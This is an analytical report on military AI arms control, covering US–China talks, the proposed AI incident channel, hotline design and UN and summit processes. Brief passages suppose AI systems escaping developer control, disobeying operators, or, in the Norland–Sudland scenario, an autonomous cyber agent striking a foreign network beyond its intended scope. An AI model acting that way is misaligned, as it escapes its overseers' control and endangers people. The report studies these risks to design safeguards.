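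| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: states could limit them with little intrusion | Warships and tanks: states relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: states accepted close inspection of a few sites | Cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: states mostly failed to agree |

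A technology can become easier to control over time. In 1964 Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States insisted on inspecting both, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos and launched its space rockets from large, well-known centres. Satellites had also improved, so the two countries could limit missiles without inspections.

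Anti-satellite weapons became harder to control. In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted talks on these weapons to cover the American space shuttle, since a vehicle that can approach a satellite to repair it could also damage it. The United States replied that the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find a good way to let the Soviet Union verify this.

AI is among the hardest cases for arms control because of what Colin Kahl calls a "double-distinguishability problem". Software with military potential, such as offensive cyber tools, is likely to sit in both civilian and military networks, and an observer can hardly tell a military drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. Kahl expects AI to spread through almost all military and civilian systems, so inspectors would have to look for it nearly everywhere.

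Qi reaches a similar conclusion about command systems. He argues that AI enters them at many points, so governments have to manage large, complex systems of people and machines, not a short list of AI tools. This is a strong objection to a general limit on military AI but a weaker one to rules on distance, which a rival can check by radar, though only once a boat is already too close.

### A race that both sides want to win

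The previous two obstacles would exist even if both countries badly wanted an agreement, but American leaders have often said they want to win. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". The department tells the armed forces to "build on" their lead and become an "AI-first" force.

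Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". She adds that AI is central to China's current five-year plan, which urges the country to "seize the commanding heights" in science and technology. In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

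In the repeated game, this belief increases the reward for cheating alone. If that reward rises from 5 to 9 and violations stay hidden for four years, δ must be at least 0.93 instead of 0.84 for an agreement to hold. The belief may also lower δ itself, since a government that expects someone to win the race soon has less reason to care about later years. Both effects would make agreement harder even if AI turned out not to be decisive.

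The emphasis on speed would also make inspections less useful. The American strategy calls for the newest commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, so a system inspected in January might be running a different model by March.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) stress how much AI could amplify a state's power. If they are right, giving up the lead would be a serious loss, and a limit that China secretly broke would be worse. But this is mainly an argument against limits on capability. Even the winner of an AI race would gain nothing from a patrol boat that fired by mistake. CNAS (2026) considers military AI the most tractable subject for talks between the United States and China, because both want to avoid unintended escalation.

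### Why China resists opening up

China worries that an agreement could lock it into second place. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office (2025) opposes "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" and stretching the concept of national security too far in AI policy. It also rejects rules that blocs of countries write on their own. Chinese officials see American export controls on advanced technology as one of those barriers, so they have reason to ask why they should discuss AI safety with a government that is trying to slow their AI industry.

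American negotiators are unlikely to trade away the controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend leaving them out of the talks and exchanging technical practices on a few shared risks. That would protect the talks from a dispute nobody can settle quickly, but it would leave China's main grievance unresolved.

Export controls also make disclosure riskier. If China told the United States which companies supplied the AI in its patrol boats, Washington could put those companies on the Entity List. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is about military secrets, but a truthful report could also harm a country's industry.

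The white paper sets out China's general view of transparency in its discussion of nuclear weapons. It says each state should decide what to disclose in light of its own security, and that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". It also says the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first. The Chinese government therefore presents its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as its most important act of transparency, but American officials would rather know how many warheads China has and where they are.

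Transparency may favour the stronger side, although this claim is not explicit in the white paper. A country with a small arsenal may rely on its enemy not knowing where the weapons are. Qi warns that AI could already help the stronger side find them, and detailed disclosure would make that easier. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks that detailed transparency from China was never likely.

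American officials reasonably object that a promise about intentions can change overnight, whereas missiles take years to build, so a cautious rival will pay more attention to the missiles. DiNanno's complaint about New START reflects this concern, as China's claim of restraint looks to him like cover for a build-up.

China does disclose some things when secrecy would gain it little. It has an agreement with Russia to give notice of ballistic missile launches, and it notified several countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. A missile in flight is hard to hide anyway. China would lose about as little by giving notice of a large exercise with uncrewed craft, but it would lose a lot by listing the conditions in which those craft fail.

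### Russia's conditions

Russia accepts that governments should discuss military AI but opposes almost every step towards limiting it. In a June 2026 working paper, the Russian Federation (2026) argued that discussing restrictions would be premature until countries agreed on a "basic language", including a definition of AI. It wants any exchange of information to be voluntary, and it considers the conduct of private companies a matter for each state.

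A year earlier, Russia told the UN secretary-general that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions on weapons that use AI. It wants countries to agree on terms first, but it rejected several that other countries have proposed, including "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement", arguing that they have no basis in law and politicise the discussion.

Russia is partly right. The previous sections showed how differently two governments can understand "human control", and a vague phrase could let powerful countries call their own weapons responsible and their rivals' weapons irresponsible. But Russia's preferred arrangement is no clearer. Each state would choose its own methods of control, which would not have to include direct control by a person. A state could use methods such as reliable design, limits on the types of target or the area of operation,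 and the ability to switch a system off.

Those last methods could be a starting point, because rivals can observe some of them. An agreement might keep autonomous boats out of a certain area without mentioning "meaningful human control". Agreeing on a definition would be harder. Russia opposes defining these weapons only by their functions, which would be an obstacle to a treaty covering any craft able to attack after losing its radio link.

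Russia also prefers to discuss the issue among the government experts in Geneva, who decide by consensus, so any participant, including Russia, can block the result. Russia calls smaller summits on responsible military AI "destructive" because their participants might later present their own rules to everyone else as finished. The United States also has doubts about the UN. Klare (2026) reports that it did not attend a UN meeting on military AI in June.

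### Who would sign, and for whom?

Even a US president who wanted an agreement would have to decide which officials should negotiate it. China's Foreign Ministry handles AI through its arms control department. AsiaOne reports that Washington has no equivalent office and divides the subject among bodies including the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon. DiNanno said arms control was only one part of a portfolio that had grown in a recent State Department reorganisation.

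Disagreement within a government slows negotiations and makes its promises less dependable. If American diplomats agreed to give China notice of autonomous patrols, naval officers would have to provide the dates, and the Pentagon might object that the notice helped China track its vessels. If no notice came, China would have to work out whether the United States had broken its word or its officials had failed to agree.

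China's government is less unified than its arms control department suggests. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, suggests talking to different Chinese ministries about different subjects, such as the Ministry of Science and Technology about AI's long-term impact. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the armed forces and at least seven ministries and agencies among those with a stake, and finds that no Chinese body has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI. The United States and China could fix some of this by sending the right people to talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, because mismatched delegations held back a meeting in 2024.

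Private ownership of AI makes limits harder to agree on. Missile factories sell to governments, which can cancel their orders if they sign a treaty, but the companies that make leading AI models sell to hospitals and banks as well as armies. The American strategy relies on hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment, so a strict limit on the underlying technology would affect much of the economy.

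AI companies know more about their models than any inspector or diplomat. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) wants governments to use this expertise in talks with China while remembering that the companies have their own interests. The Center for American Progress points out that AI developers in each country compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals. A company might agree to testing that slowed everyone down, but it would not want to show an inspector a training method that a competitor could copy.

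The Pentagon has also moved against companies' own limits on military use of their AI. Its strategy requires "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services and favours models without usage policies that might restrict lawful military applications. Some of those policies are public, so a Chinese analyst could read them to learn what an American supplier would not allow, although they would never satisfy a treaty inspector.

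### What Cold War rivals had

Kahl answers such pessimism by noting that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and limited their nuclear arsenals while they were bitter rivals. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible in tense periods too. Hostility alone therefore cannot explain the lack of agreement on military AI.

Wanting an advantage does not rule out a deal either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration sought both stability and American advantage, among other aims, when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Both sides can expect to gain if they value different things. For example, Norland might accept a limit on jamming because its drones depend on radio, while Sudland might accept it because its early-warning network depends on radio.

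When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles, they had three advantages that today's governments lack with military AI. By 1972, satellites could count missile silos without anyone's permission. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so a freeze did not leave either country far behind. And only two countries had to agree. Today, satellites cannot see AI software, the Pentagon believes it is ahead and wants to stay there, and an agreement between any two of the three main powers would leave the third free to keep building.

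The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened the superpowers by bringing them close to nuclear war, and they set up their first hotline the following year, in 1963. No AI failure has yet brought two nuclear powers that close to war, so officials who want restraint have a harder time persuading those who want speed. But the danger of nuclear war is as real as it was then, and it gives all three governments a reason to keep AI accidents from spreading.

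The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* predicts that future negotiators will concentrate on weapons that threaten nuclear forces and are visible enough to monitor, and on behaviour that could escalate a crisis. For military AI, more of the possible agreements would cover behaviour, because most limits on software would have to wait for better ways to verify compliance.

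Domestic politics can also change what a country will accept. In a book on agreements between adversaries, Vaynman argues that a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, because rivals become less sure what to expect and may prefer to hedge or take a calculated risk. The Soviet Union resisted close inspections in the first round of INF talks. After Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mostly protecting waste and incompetence rather than military strength, and accepted the inspections.

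## What have the United States and China agreed, and would an incident channel work?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create an incident channel for AI, but so far they have agreed on little else about it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

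### From unofficial talks to Geneva

Experts from the two countries were discussing AI and national security years before their governments did. The Brookings–Tsinghua Track II dialogue began in 2019. In the podcast *From Geneva*, Hass and Edelman (2026) draw on Edelman's seven years in it to discuss both countries' worries about AI-enabled cyber and biological threats, and why such talks matter despite the rivalry. AsiaOne reports that the participants' work helps inform official discussions.

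American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* interprets the choice of lead agencies as a sign that the two governments had different aims. China seemed to see the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

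Xu and Yang (2024), in *Talks open window for cooperation*, reported that both sides called the meeting "constructive". The two countries later agreed to arrange a second round and a video call between regional military commanders, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The commanders spoke that September, but the second round of AI talks did not follow. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on AI.

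Asia Society blames the collapse of the Geneva talks mainly on staffing. It says the American officials were generalists with little technical capacity or authority over the most advanced models, so no agency had a reason to keep the talks going after the change of president. The explanation is plausible, but the new administration could have sent different people if it had wanted to continue. The main result of the period was the two presidents' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which they made at a separate meeting in Lima.

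### The Beijing and Washington summits

The 2026 summits restarted talks. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). A few days later, China's Foreign Ministry announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Asia Society notes that Washington issued no matching statement.

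Few details had appeared by July, when *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported the views of former American officials. One of them, the former diplomat Jeannette Chu, argued that talking helps the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This gives Washington good reason to take part and Beijing good reason to disclose very little.

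In September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before Xi's state visit. Lonergan reports that American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks, but trade negotiators now led the discussion.

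Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
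|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the two texts probably mean the same thing. Elsewhere the term usually means a machine far more capable than any human. An officer who read it that way might not count an incident caused by a faulty patrol drone as an "SI incident", so the two governments should at least list some examples.

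According to Lonergan, a separate Chinese account of the leaders' meeting also affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The Chinese list of results says the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Two days later, China said it would keep talking to the United States about AI but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

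### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on the speech, notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

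Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A drone that fires one warning shot on its own would fall under the broader version but probably not the narrower one, because few people would call a single shot a major operation.

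It's unclear which version, if either, Beijing accepts. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, relies on Bessent's account and quotes no Chinese official. China's September statement about human control somewhat supports his account, but it doesn't mention military operations. Bessent's account is therefore good evidence of what Washington thinks China agreed to, but much weaker evidence that China made a commitment.

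The November exchange on AI may have been the Shenzhen meeting itself. Prokerala interpreted the American text that way in a September report. Neither government appears to have announced a separate November round of talks between AI officials, though the officials could have met without publicity.

The military memorandum was also unfinished just before Shenzhen. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), the Russian magazine Profile's summary of a South China Morning Post report, attributes the slow progress to disagreements within the American administration. Bessent did not mention the memorandum in the remarks Reuters reported.

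Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. Reuters reports that tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce would probably be settled there, but it mentions no planned agreement on AI.

### Which incidents would the channel cover?

Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents "involving its models", as EconoTimes paraphrases him. That wording fits a commercial model that escapes its developer's control or helps criminals attack a power company. The military memorandum would presumably cover encounters between ships and aircraft, and it might not mention AI. A fault in an army's cyber software could therefore fall outside both arrangements.

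Tianjiao Jiang, the Fudan University professor who proposed red lines around nuclear command, suggests closing this gap with a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that automated cyber systems could escalate a conflict before people have time to intervene. A government could use the line to report that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

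Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes putting the channel inside a standing body, where the two countries would agree on definitions, routinely share information, notify each other of incidents and review incidents afterwards. Its military and civilian subgroups would include technical officials and people from industry and cybersecurity. For military AI in the physical world, such as drones, the two countries would adapt their existing defence channels. This division is sensible because the officers who discuss encounters at sea already know one another and have rules to refer to.

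The two countries might not even agree on what counts as an incident. Lonergan points out that China considers AI's risks to the ruling party's security as well as to international security. Chinese officials might want to report a foreign chatbot that spreads forbidden political material, which American officials would not regard as an incident. Limiting reportable incidents to a short list of physical damage, disrupted networks and loss of control over a machine would avoid this disagreement.

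### How a call would work

The best-known precedent is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters had taken about half a day to reach Kennedy. The hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones, and each side wrote in its own language, so nobody had to interpret a tone of voice or translate during a live conversation.

In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying towards the area to investigate. Without the message, they might have thought the aircraft were joining the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours.

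The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a closer model for AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open these offices in their capitals and staff them around the clock. The centers exchange notices in fixed formats, including notices of missile launches, and national leaders don't have to take part. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use them for cyber incidents too.

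An AI channel should rely on a similar office, because the first message will probably concern a fault that no leader has heard of yet. Each government could authorise its duty officers in advance to send a few kinds of factual message. Leaders would still decide whether to apologise, offer compensation or accept blame. Bessent's Treasury Department has led the American side of the talks but does not command cyber forces, so the channel would also need someone who can reach the commander responsible for the system involved.

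The trigger should be something an officer can observe quickly. For instance, a government might have to send a message within 30 minutes of learning that one of its automated systems had disrupted the other side's military network, or had stopped obeying its operators near the other side's forces. The rule shouldn't depend on whether the act was deliberate, because finding out could take days. The affected side should also be able to start the exchange, since the owner of a faulty system may not know what it has done.

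The message itself could be short:

- what the system affected, and when;
- whether the act was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation;
- what the sender has done to stop it;
- when the sender will provide more information.

The sender would not have to reveal its code or how its software entered the network. It should avoid guessing, because a government that reports an accident and then has to withdraw the claim will find it harder to persuade anyone next time.

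Officers would also need to know that a message was real. AI can now imitate a general's voice, which makes a written channel more useful than it was in 1963. The two countries could protect it with digital signatures. Each office would keep a secret key on a machine disconnected from the internet, and the offices would exchange matching public keys in person. The receiver would check each message with the sender's public key, and the check would fail if someone had altered the message or written it without the secret key.

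A signature would still not prove that the officer was telling the truth, and anyone who stole the signing key could forge messages. A defence attaché at the sender's embassy could confirm the most serious messages in person. This would take longer, so the receiver should begin basic precautions before the confirmation arrives.

The line also has to keep working when other networks fail. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is working on CATALINK, a resilient global communications system to help prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. But equipment alone is not enough. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the same institute, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before they face an AI crisis. Operators of the Moscow hotline tested it every hour, so they would have known quickly if it had stopped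 working.

While the facts are unclear, the receiver's duty officer should acknowledge the message, preserve the records and check whether the harmful activity has stopped. The receiver's armed forces can block the attack, disconnect damaged computers and put defences on alert. If the activity has stopped, they should avoid striking back for an agreed period. They can wait without believing the sender, as long as they accept that a short delay would do less harm than attacking over a malfunction.

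### A cyber defence strikes the wrong network

Jiang's concern is that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity and the other country might treat the response as an attack. Suppose Norland's air force uses an AI agent that can disable any computer attacking its network, even one abroad. At 2 a.m. criminals take over a server in Sudland and use it to attack Norland:

1. **2:00:20.** The agent disables the server. It doesn't know that the server also carries data from Sudland's coastal radars, and several radar screens go blank.
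2. **2:00:45.** Sudland's automated defence traces the strike to Norland and disables two air force servers there.
3. **2:04.** A Norland officer sees that the agent has acted abroad. She restricts it to blocking traffic on Norland's own network.
4. **2:09.** Norland's duty officer sends a signed message: an automated defence disabled a server in Sudland at 2:00, the cause is under investigation, the activity has stopped, and another message will follow at 3:00.
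5. **2:11.** Sudland's duty officer acknowledges the message and restricts Sudland's own system in the same way. Sudland's generals had suspected that Norland was blinding their radars before an air raid. They put fighters on alert but keep them on the ground.
6. **3:00.** Norland sends the time and source of the original attack. Sudland's engineers find the criminals' software on their own server.

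The channel came too late to stop the automated exchange, which was over in 25 seconds. It still helped, because Sudland's generals had not yet decided how to respond to the blank screens. The incident would not have happened under a rule that let automated defences block attacks but required a person's approval before they struck foreign networks. Norland might resist such a rule because waiting for approval would give real attackers more time.

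Norland also had to reveal that its agent could disable a military server in Sudland, and Sudland's engineers would now look for the weakness the agent had used. Sudland did not have to disclose that its radars had failed, because the acknowledgement required no damage report. Norland could have used such a report to learn exactly when the coast was undefended.

The case is harder if Norland's software records the strike as a routine success and nobody reads the log. Sudland would then have to ask what happened, and Norland's duty officer would need a way to search the records of every military cyber unit. Norland would have to make its own agencies report to one office before opening a line to Sudland.

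### Would the other side believe the message?

A government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message to buy time. A calculation with invented numbers shows what would make an explanation convincing. Suppose that Sudland's officers first put the chance of an accident at 30 per cent. They think that Norland would report 90 per cent of accidents, but would also claim an accident after 45 per cent of deliberate attacks. The message raises their estimate only to 46 per cent, since

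(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.45) ≈ 0.46.

Now suppose the message counts only if Norland stops the activity and provides records Sudland can check. If the officers think Norland would do this after only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, the message raises their estimate to about 89 per cent. The governments should therefore agree in advance on what evidence will accompany a report. A deliberate attacker could still stop after getting what it wanted, so Sudland should keep its defences on alert.

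A channel can also make silence more alarming. With the same figures, if Sudland's officers expected a report with evidence and received nothing, they would lower their estimate of the chance of an accident from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent. Silence would have changed their estimate much less before the channel existed. If Norland's officers were only waiting for permission to speak, Sudland would be drawing the wrong conclusion.

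### Would anyone in Beijing answer?

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the usefulness of the existing military crisis line, AsiaOne reports. She cites China's refusal to answer American calls about the balloon in February 2023. She also argues that China's rigid hierarchy discourages junior officers from acting on their own in dealings with Americans. In her view, nobody wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

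The balloon is a useful test because China did offer an innocent explanation, that a civilian airship had drifted off course. The United States rejected the claim that it was civilian. After an American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the shootdown had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation. The refusal was therefore partly a protest, though it may also have been a sign of slow decisions.

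China has interrupted other channels in protest too. In August 2022 it cancelled several military meetings, including talks on safety at sea, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. At their leaders' summit in November 2023, both governments pledged to restart paused defence talks, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A commentary published on China-US Focus called an AI incidents hotline "of questionable value" because of such problems with earlier crisis channels.

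One reply is that less political channels survive. The two armed forces held their annual maritime safety meeting in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, while their leaders met in Shenzhen. According to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), the two militaries reviewed how each side had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and discussed topics for 2027. Godek and Elmgren use these talks as their model and argue that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. Their argument supports a routine AI dialogue, but a planned annual meeting is little evidence that anyone would answer an unexpected message outside working hours.

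A better reply is that many useful messages require no discussion. If an American system malfunctions, China's duty officer only has to receive the report and pass it on. The report could calm China's leaders even if they said nothing for two days. Freeman's objection is much stronger when the faulty system is Chinese, because a Chinese officer would have to tell the Americans about it before the leadership had decided how to explain it.

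Xi could reduce that problem by approving the form of the message in advance. An officer who sent "under investigation" would then be following an order rather than taking a political risk. The two presidents have already agreed that the channel should exist, so asking them to authorise its first messages seems reasonable. But despite an agreement, either government could still switch the channel off in protest, and China has done this before when relations were at their worst.

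Lonergan thinks the September arrangements should be judged as confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they include no enforcement or verification. She draws on Cold War experience but expects both the rivalry and the technology to create new difficulties. Her classification fits the incident channel, because neither side gives up weapons in exchange for alerts.

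The two governments could find out fairly easily whether Freeman is right. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by AI Safety in China warns that a malfunction could look like a deliberate attack, and suggests joint or parallel exercises based on AI scenarios. Officers could also exchange short test messages at unannounced times. If Beijing regularly took six hours to acknowledge a test, American commanders would at least know not to treat a six-hour silence in a crisis as an admission of guilt.

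## What have the summits and the United Nations achieved?

Since 2023, most governments have acknowledged, in summit declarations or United Nations resolutions, that military AI could cause miscalculation or unintended escalation. But none of these texts requires a state to tell a rival about a malfunction, answer a call in a crisis or keep its drones away from another country's ships. These are the main texts on military AI in general:

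| Text | Who accepted it | What it contains on escalation and crises |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Acknowledges the risk of unintended escalation |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Nearly 60 states by late 2024, including the United States but not China or Russia | Testing, training and a way to switch off a system that misbehaves |
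| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 states, including the United States but not China | Safeguards against malfunction; encouragement to develop confidence-building measures |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239, December 2024 | 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against | A request for states' views |
| General Assembly resolution 80/58, December 2025 | 167 votes to 5, with China in favour and the United States and Russia against | A three-day discussion |
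| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present, without the United States or China | Encouragement to share information about national oversight |

### The declaration and the summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. Its endorsers agreed that senior officials should oversee the riskiest uses of military AI, that operators should learn to avoid automation bias, and that armed forces should test each system for its intended uses. They also agreed that armed forces should be able to detect unintended behaviour and shut down a system that shows it.

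A state can do all of this without involving other states, so the declaration is useful against accidental escalation but much less useful once an accident has happened. Suppose one of Norland's patrol vessels fired on a Sudland boat by mistake. If Norland had followed the declaration, it could probably stop the vessel quickly, but it would have no duty to tell Sudland that the shot was a mistake.

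The declaration also depended heavily on the United States, which organised the effort. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the United States has suspended its work on the declaration despite considerable support for it among like-minded states. The other endorsers can still keep their promises.

The Netherlands started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which companies and researchers attend as well as governments. Because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the organisers did not invite it. Afina explains in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that the Blueprint adopted in Seoul set out principles such as compliance with international law and safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences.

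The least demanding summit text won the broadest support among the major powers. Both the United States and China accepted the Hague document, which mostly listed concerns. China withdrew its support in Seoul, where the text was more detailed and included a commitment on nuclear weapons, and the United States withdrew its support in A Coruña. More demanding texts may have put some governments off, but the United States had also changed presidents between the last two summits and become more hostile to international rules on AI. Its withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that the A Coruña text was too demanding.

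The summits will continue in Nairobi in April 2027. Just Security notes that the United States has not rejected them as firmly as it has rejected a UN role in governing AI. The summits could be one of the few places where American officials still discuss the subject with a large group of countries.

### From a report to a three-day meeting

The General Assembly resolutions have done more to organise discussion than to change what armed forces do. In resolution 79/239, the Assembly asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject.

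In their replies, states listed miscalculation, unintended escalation and shorter times for targeting decisions among the main dangers, and they named confidence-building measures as one of eleven priorities for future talks. In his conclusions, Guterres encouraged states to work out such measures within their regions. This makes sense because neighbours already know which borders and waters are dangerous, but regional measures would not help with a crisis between the United States and China.

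Guterres also recommended a dedicated process on military AI, open to all countries. The Assembly responded with resolution 80/58, which provided for three days of informal exchanges in 2026. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution, but now argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would be a gross violation of national sovereignty.

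A General Assembly resolution needs only a majority, so five opponents could not stop the meeting. But the opponents did not have to attend, and the United States stayed away when the talks opened in Geneva on 15 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants warned that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and raise the risk of unintended escalation. They considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They did not reach consensus, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure.

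States agreed more about what to do next. Most wanted a new UN process, according to Just Security, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Some wanted it to focus on specific subjects such as confidence-building measures. China supported a new process and accused the United States, which did not attend, of weak oversight of its AI companies.

Russia said it could accept a dialogue that worked by consensus and included all the major powers. It suggested holding the dialogue in the UN Disarmament Commission, an advisory body in which every member has a veto. The United States had already objected to putting emerging technologies on the commission's agenda that year, and this objection kept the commission from meeting formally. Russia's proposal therefore looked cooperative but had little chance of producing results soon.

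A working group's voting rule would largely determine what it could achieve. With majority voting, most countries could adopt a detailed text that the United States and Russia would ignore. A consensus rule might persuade both to take part, because either could block a result it disliked, but the text would probably be weaker. Consensus is the better choice for crisis communication, since a contact list is of little use without the countries most likely to need it. A majority text might still be worth having for general principles.

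The timing also made it harder to create such a group. The Assembly's First Committee met in October, a month before governments had to decide the future of the separate talks on autonomous weapons. States could start a new process without knowing whether it would duplicate those talks, or wait and lose momentum. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, notes that Resolution 80/58 had also asked it for a written factual summary of the Geneva exchanges for that session. Such a summary can help diplomats see where governments disagree, but it does not bind any government.

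### The talks on autonomous weapons

The separate talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. If each party independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all 128 would accept it only about 28 per cent of the time. But most small states would not stand alone against the rest, so the main difficulty is satisfying a few military powers, and doing so tends to weaken the text for everyone.

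A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to draft elements of an agreement without deciding whether the agreement would be legally binding. Most support is for a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict the rest. States still disagree about which weapons belong in each tier.

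WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft grew from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, reports that 66 of these states were parties to the convention. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, their chair said in a United Nations transcript.

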